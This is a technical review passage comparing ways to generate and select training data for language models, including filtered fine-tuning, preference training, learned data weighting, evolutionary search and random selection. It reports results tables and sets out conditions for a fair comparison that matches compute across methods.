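Policy gradients need many rewards, and with a large learner each reward is noisy and takes a lot of compute to measure. Other methods use the same measurements with less compute or do without them. Training a generator by reinforcement learning is worth the extra compute only if it works better than these simpler methods.

### Filtered fine-tuning

The closest rival is filtered fine-tuning, which SEAL uses. Suppose the reward is 1 for a successful text and 0 for a failed one, and let $p$ be the probability of success. The REINFORCE gradient is then

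$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(x)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(x)\right] = p\;\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(x) \mid R(x) = 1\right].$$

Failed texts have a reward of zero, so they add nothing to the gradient. The rest is the gradient of ordinary supervised training on the successes, multiplied by a factor $p$ that only changes the step size. Strictly, this holds for one small step on fresh samples. Filtered fine-tuning usually makes several passes over the same successes, so it moves the generator further than the derivation covers.

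Filtering out failures leaves the average update unchanged, because making successes more likely also makes failures less likely. But it adds noise. Without a baseline, each success has weight 1 and each failure weight 0, so the mean squared weight is $p$, where $p$ is the success rate. With a baseline of $p$, the weights are $1-p$ and $-p$, and the mean square is $p(1-p)$. If 90% of texts succeed, the mean square is 0.9 without the baseline and 0.09 with it. If only 10% succeed, the values are 0.1 and 0.09, so filtering adds very little noise when the generator usually fails.

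Filtering also ignores degrees of success. The three film reviews A, B and C had rewards of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4. With a threshold of 0.3, B and C count as equal successes, and the expected update to C's logit is +0.10, although it was slightly negative with the original rewards. SEAL keeps the best list for each passage instead of setting a threshold, but it ignores how much better that list was than the others.

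*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* shows that filtered fine-tuning can make a generator worse. The study repeated SEAL's passage task with Qwen3-8B and four versions of the instructions. Two were SEAL's own prompts for implications and for rewrites. In the other two, the model wrote its own instructions for turning a passage into training text and chose settings such as the learning rate. In one of these, the model also saw the two best and two worst sets of instructions so far, taken from an archive that began with SEAL's. Every version tested 750 training texts per round and kept the best two for each passage. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 200 new passages, with margins of error of about 3 points for most entries.

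| Instructions | Untrained | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL's, implications | 20.3 | 26.3 | 23.9 | 27.9 | 27.4 |
| SEAL's, rewrites | 50.3 | 46.9 | 45.6 | 43.6 | 40.7 |
| Model's own | 26.3 | 27.9 | 27.9 | 28.1 | 28.7 |
| Model's own, with archive | 4.4 | 39.5 | 45.1 | 37.7 | 36.5 |

The best result came from a human-written prompt before any training. Four rounds of training then lowered the score by almost 10 points, whereas rewrites had gained 6 points in SEAL's own experiments. The rewrites also became shorter, perhaps because the filter favoured safe, brief versions that left out facts. Unlike SEAL, the study left the original passage out of the training text, used a reasoning model and kept two texts per passage instead of one. These differences might explain the opposite results.

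The version with the archive started badly because the model chose too high a learning rate. SEAL's prompts contributed a lot to its later peak, since they remained the two best entries throughout. Both versions also lost variety. The similarity between the five sets of instructions in a round, where 1 means identical, rose from 0.79 to about 0.92 without the archive and from 0.81 to 0.98 with it. Without a policy-gradient run for comparison, it is unclear whether reinforcement learning would have avoided the decline.

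### Learning from better and worse examples

Preference training uses some of the information in failures. *Montessori-Instruct* (Li, Yu and Xiong, 2024) applied it to instruction data, in which each example is a request and an answer. The generator, Llama3-8B-Instruct, wrote about 10,000 examples. For each example, a copy of the learner took a single Adam step on it, and the example's influence was the resulting drop in loss on a set of reference examples. OptimSyn estimates this drop from gradients instead of measuring it directly.

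Two examples from the same prompt formed a preference pair if one had positive influence and the other negative. DPO trained the generator on 6,792 such pairs. Only the sign of the influence decides which example is better, so a barely helpful example counts as much as a very helpful one. The trained generator then wrote 10,000 new examples for an 8-billion-parameter learner.

The next table compares sources of those 10,000 examples. The win rate, corrected for length, is how often a judge model preferred the learner's answers to those of a learner trained on examples from the untrained generator. MT-Bench rates conversations out of 10, and GSM8K is a set of school math problems.

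| Source of examples | Win rate | MT-Bench | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained generator | 50.0 | 6.49 | 58.8 |
| GPT-4o | 55.0 | 5.92 | 50.4 |
| Generator trained on GPT-4o's ratings | 53.4 | 6.73 | 58.8 |
| Generator trained on influence | 54.9 | 6.90 | 58.8 |
| Same, after a second round | 56.8 | 7.09 | 60.1 |

The abstract reports a relative improvement of 46.24% on MT-Bench, but the score rose by 6.4% in the first round. The 46.24% figure compares gains over a learner with no fine-tuning, which scored 5.60. Training the generator on GPT-4o's quality ratings, without measuring the learner, gave 58% of the first-round gain on MT-Bench and 70% of the gain in win rate.

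These are 2024 models, so the result for GPT-4o is weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026. The transfer test may matter more today. In that test, a generator trained for a 1.1-billion-parameter learner also wrote better data than the untrained generator for four learners of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. A small learner can therefore provide a useful signal for larger ones, at least for general instructions.

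Measuring influence added 5.8 seconds per example for the 8-billion-parameter learner, or about 16 hours for 10,000 examples. OptimSyn's lead over Montessori-Instruct doesn't show that GRPO is better than preference pairs, because the methods also differ in what they train. OptimSyn trains a rubric writer instead of the generator.

### Differentiable weights and words

Someone who only wants to weight existing examples doesn't need sampling. The weights are continuous and validation loss changes smoothly with them, so ordinary derivatives are enough. The metagradient, which Thrush and colleagues use as a reward for a generator, can adjust each example's weight directly.

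*Learning Data Manipulation for Augmentation and Weighting* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2019) derives this method from reinforcement learning. Ordinary supervised training is equivalent to optimising a policy whose reward is 1 for every example in the dataset and minus infinity for everything else. The method learns weights by replacing the constant 1 with an adjustable number for each example, and it learns augmentation by extending the reward to altered copies of the examples.

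For augmentation, they masked a few words in each sentence and let BERT fill the gaps. A choice between words has no useful derivative, so they used the Gumbel-softmax approximation, which feeds the learner a blend of word vectors $\sum_k y_k e_k$ with

$$y_k = \frac{\exp\left((\log p_k + g_k)/\tau\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left((\log p_j + g_j)/\tau\right)}.$$

Here $p_k$ is BERT's probability for word $k$, $g_k$ is random noise and $\tau$ is a temperature. At low temperatures one word gets nearly all the weight, but a small change in BERT's probabilities still changes the blend slightly. The gradient of the validation loss can therefore pass back through the learner's training step to update BERT.

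Hu and colleagues tested both methods with 40 training examples and 2 to 5 validation examples per class. The table shows accuracy averaged over 15 runs.

| Method | Five-level sentiment | Film reviews | Question types |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT classifier | 33.3 | 63.6 | 88.3 |
| Same, also trained on the validation examples | 35.9 | 63.7 | 88.4 |
| Dictionary synonyms | 32.5 | 62.7 | 88.3 |
| Word replacement by a fixed BERT | 34.8 | 63.7 | 88.3 |
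| Learned word replacement | 37.0 | 65.6 | 89.2 |
| Learned weights | 36.5 | 64.8 | 89.0 |

Learned word replacement beat the plain classifier by 3.7 points on the sentiment task. But simply adding the ten validation examples to the training set gave 2.5 of those points. The remaining lead of 1.2 points has a standard error of about 0.9, so it could be noise.

Learned weights helped much more when the classes were unbalanced. With 20 examples of one class and 1,000 of the other, accuracy rose from 54.9% to 75.1%, while weighting each class by its rarity gave only 57.4%. Word replacement gave accuracy near 50% in this setting because BERT had learned from the same unbalanced data and often changed the labels.

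*A Multi-Level Optimization Framework for End-to-End Text Augmentation* (Somayajula, Song and Xie, 2022) added another level. A summarisation model trains on weighted news articles and their summaries, then summarises each review. The classifier trains on the original reviews and their summaries, and the method adjusts the weights of the news articles to reduce the classifier's validation loss. Each level takes a single gradient step instead of training fully. When the classifier's task was film reviews, most articles with weights near 1 were about films and media, while most with weights near 0 were about subjects such as healthcare and law.

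With 5% of the Yelp training reviews, accuracy was 63.5% without augmentation, 72.5% with a separately trained summariser and 74.6% with the full method. With all the reviews, the figures were 85.4%, 87.5% and 87.8%. So most of the benefit came from adding summaries, and feedback from the classifier added at most 2.1 points on this dataset. The gains were smaller still for RoBERTa, a pretrained classifier, at 0.2 to 0.6 points with all the data.

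Another problem with the small-data result is that the 500 training reviews apparently came with 10,000 labelled validation reviews, since Somayajula and colleagues describe shrinking only the training set. Anyone with that many labelled reviews could train on most of them, and training on 10,000 reviews gave 85.4% without augmentation.

*DataRater* (Calian, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) applied learned weights to pretraining. Storing a weight for each text would be impractical at that scale, so a model with 50 million parameters reads each text and outputs a score. A softmax turns the scores in a batch into weights. The score model learns from metagradients computed through two training steps of a learner with 400 million parameters and averaged over eight such learners. Once the score model is trained, DataRater discards the texts with the lowest scores.

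The best share to discard was 75% for The Pile, 50% for a lightly filtered web corpus and 10% for C4, which is carefully cleaned. A learner with 1 billion parameters then matched ordinary training with up to 46.6% less compute, even counting the compute used for scoring. On C4 the gains were small and some test results got worse. Across learners from 50 million to 1 billion parameters, the method improved results in 73 of 84 comparisons. The Pile is a weak benchmark for selection because training on just one of its domains can beat a leading selection method, but the compute needed also fell clearly on the lightly filtered web corpus.

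Training the score model took 58.4% of the compute used for one training run of a 1-billion-parameter model. At the highest saving, the total compute saved exceeds that amount during the second run of that size. The score model is a strong alternative to a reinforcement-learning selector, but it can't write new text. Calian and colleagues suggest using it to filter synthetic data. An untrained generator would then produce varied texts, and the score model would remove the weaker ones.

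### Prompting, filtering and evolutionary search

A prompted model can write training text without further training. Larger generators wrote more useful mathematics problems in *SPARQ* (Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues, 2025). A learner with 9 billion parameters improved by about 5, 7.5 and 9 points when trained on problems from generators with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, respectively. Size isn't the only factor, since *Ask to Distill* found that a trained copy of the learner could write better questions than the untrained teacher, though that teacher was no larger than the learner.

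*On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026) compares prompting with R-Zero, which trains its generator. The prompted model gets only topic names and writes questions with answers and explanations. One filter then keeps a question only if the model reaches the same answer in a fresh attempt and after rewording the question. A second filter removes questions that the learner already answers correctly every time.

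The learner then trains by self-distillation. Its teacher is a slow-moving average of the learner, and the teacher also receives the generated answer and explanation. The table shows average scores on general knowledge, science and common-sense tests for two Gemma 4 models, E2B and E4B. In the columns with reasoning, the averages also include school mathematics.

| Training | E2B | E2B, reasoning | E4B | E4B, reasoning |
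|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3 | 58.4 | 46.1 | 71.3 |
| Prompted questions, GRPO | 39.3 | 60.1 | 47.3 | 71.3 |
| R-Zero | 41.8 | 61.6 | 47.0 | 72.9 |
| Prompted questions, self-distillation | 45.6 | 63.0 | 52.2 | 76.0 |

The full method beat R-Zero in every column without training the generator by reinforcement learning. The gain seems to have come from self-distillation rather than from the prompted questions. In the second row, the learner trained on those questions with GRPO, as R-Zero's does, and did worse than R-Zero in three of four cases. The questions from R-Zero's trained generator may therefore have been better. This is only tentative evidence, because the R-Zero scores come from a reimplementation and R-Zero's labels come from majority votes. Using self-distillation on questions from R-Zero's generator would test the explanation more directly.

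SPARQ also tested quality-diversity search, an evolutionary method that keeps a varied collection of good solutions. Each problem gets labels for the skills it requires, such as algebra or factoring. The search keeps the hardest solvable problems for each combination of skills and prompts the generator for variations on them. The simpler alternative always prompts for variations on randomly chosen problems from the original 7,500. Both methods generated 320,000 problems, and the learner attempted each problem 16 times to measure its solve rate.

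The search's usable problems covered about 3,000 combinations of skills, compared with 2,000 for the simple method. But the learner's accuracy on MATH rose from 38% to only 44% with the search, and to 47% with the simple method. Harder problems were more often faulty, so the search kept choosing faulty problems as models for new ones, exploiting its difficulty score much as a policy gradient can. It also produced fewer usable training examples from the same number of problems.

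Filtering the finished collection worked better. Havrilla and colleagues took the problems from the simple method and chose training sets of equal size, with one solution per problem. Choosing for both difficulty and variety beat random choice by up to 3 points. A model trained on 32,000 examples chosen this way reached 45.5%, close to the 47% reached with 500,000 examples. The filter reduced the computation needed for training, but measuring the solve rates had already required millions of attempts.

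### Random selection

Random selection is even simpler. *Rethinking Data Selection* (Pandia, Misra and Ettinger, 2026) compared it with selection by five difficulty scores, training models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on between 1% and 75% of the data from three multiple-choice datasets. Random selection was competitive throughout and often the best. The most successful difficulty score varied between datasets, so a developer would not know in advance which one to use.

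Their explanation is coverage. They group the training examples into clusters and compare the shares of the clusters in the full data, $P$, with those in the selected subset, $Q$, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence

$$\tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q).$$

Random subsets had the lowest divergence in every case, and the rank correlation between divergence and accuracy was between −0.71 and −0.90. Some of this correlation may come from subset size, because larger subsets resemble the full data more closely and also train better models.

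A more direct test supports the explanation. Pandia and colleagues selected one example from each of many clusters. This method did about as well as random selection on the three datasets, where a random sample already covers the data. On Tülu 3, which mixes many kinds of instruction data, it beat all the other methods when only a small percentage of the data was selected.

A scoring method can beat random selection. *PPL-Factory* (2026) compares selection methods on a mathematics task, using a model with 8 billion parameters that scored 71.4% after training on all the data. Data Whisperer, which scores examples by how well they work as demonstrations in a prompt, beat random selection at every size, but choosing the text that the model found hardest to predict did worse.

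| Selection | 1% of data | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.1 | 64.2 | 65.7 |
| Hardest to predict | 56.3 | 60.9 | 59.7 |
| Data Whisperer | 62.6 | 69.7 | 72.5 |

*ClusterUCB* (2025) also reports that gradient-based methods beat random choice by a large margin on average over four benchmarks. These methods select examples whose gradients resemble those of a target task. They have an advantage when the pool contains many kinds of data and only some of it suits the target. All the training data in the three datasets of Pandia and colleagues already came from the task itself.

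Most such comparisons give each method the same number of examples, which leaves out the computation needed to choose them. Scoring a text takes one forward pass through the model, and training on it takes roughly three times as much computation. Suppose a selector the same size as the learner scores the whole pool and keeps 5%. With the compute used to score the pool and train on that 5%, the learner could instead train once on a random 38% of the pool. Four of the five difficulty scores in *Rethinking Data Selection* take far more computation, because they first require fine-tuning a model on the full dataset.

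*Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection* (2025) cites evidence that earlier selection methods are rarely the best choice when compute is taken into account. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) concludes that simple rules or random sampling are more efficient under a limited budget, unless a small model can select the data for larger ones.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

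Each of the comparisons in the next table leaves at least one important difference between the methods.

| Comparison | Held equal | Not held equal |
|---|---|---|
| Montessori-Instruct and its untrained generator | Number of examples, learner | Compute, use of reference examples |
| Learned word replacement and BERT trained on all labels | Labelled data, learner | Compute |
| Learned summaries and no augmentation | Training reviews, learner | Compute, use of validation labels |
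| DataRater and unfiltered text | Learner | Compute for training the score model |
| SPARQ's search and random variation | Problems generated, attempts per problem | Number of usable training examples |
| Prompted questions with self-distillation and R-Zero | Starting model | How the learner trains |

To find out whether a generator trained by reinforcement learning is worthwhile, the owner of the film reviews should give every method the same 500 training reviews and 200 held-back reviews, and allow the baseline to train on all 700. The final test should use other reviews that no method has used for rewards, filters or choosing settings. With every method, the learner should start from the same parameters and train with the same algorithm for the same number of steps.

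The compute budget for reinforcement learning has to include failed attempts, reward calculations and the generator's training. The untrained generator should get an equal budget to try several prompts, write more reviews and filter them. Otherwise, the difference in compute could explain any difference in results.

If the owner will use the text to train a single learner, a comparison between methods should equalise total compute. If the same generator will supply text for many learners, the compute used to train it is spread over all of them, and a comparison with equal numbers of examples becomes more relevant. Relying on that second comparison requires evidence that the text also helps learners that did not supply the rewards.
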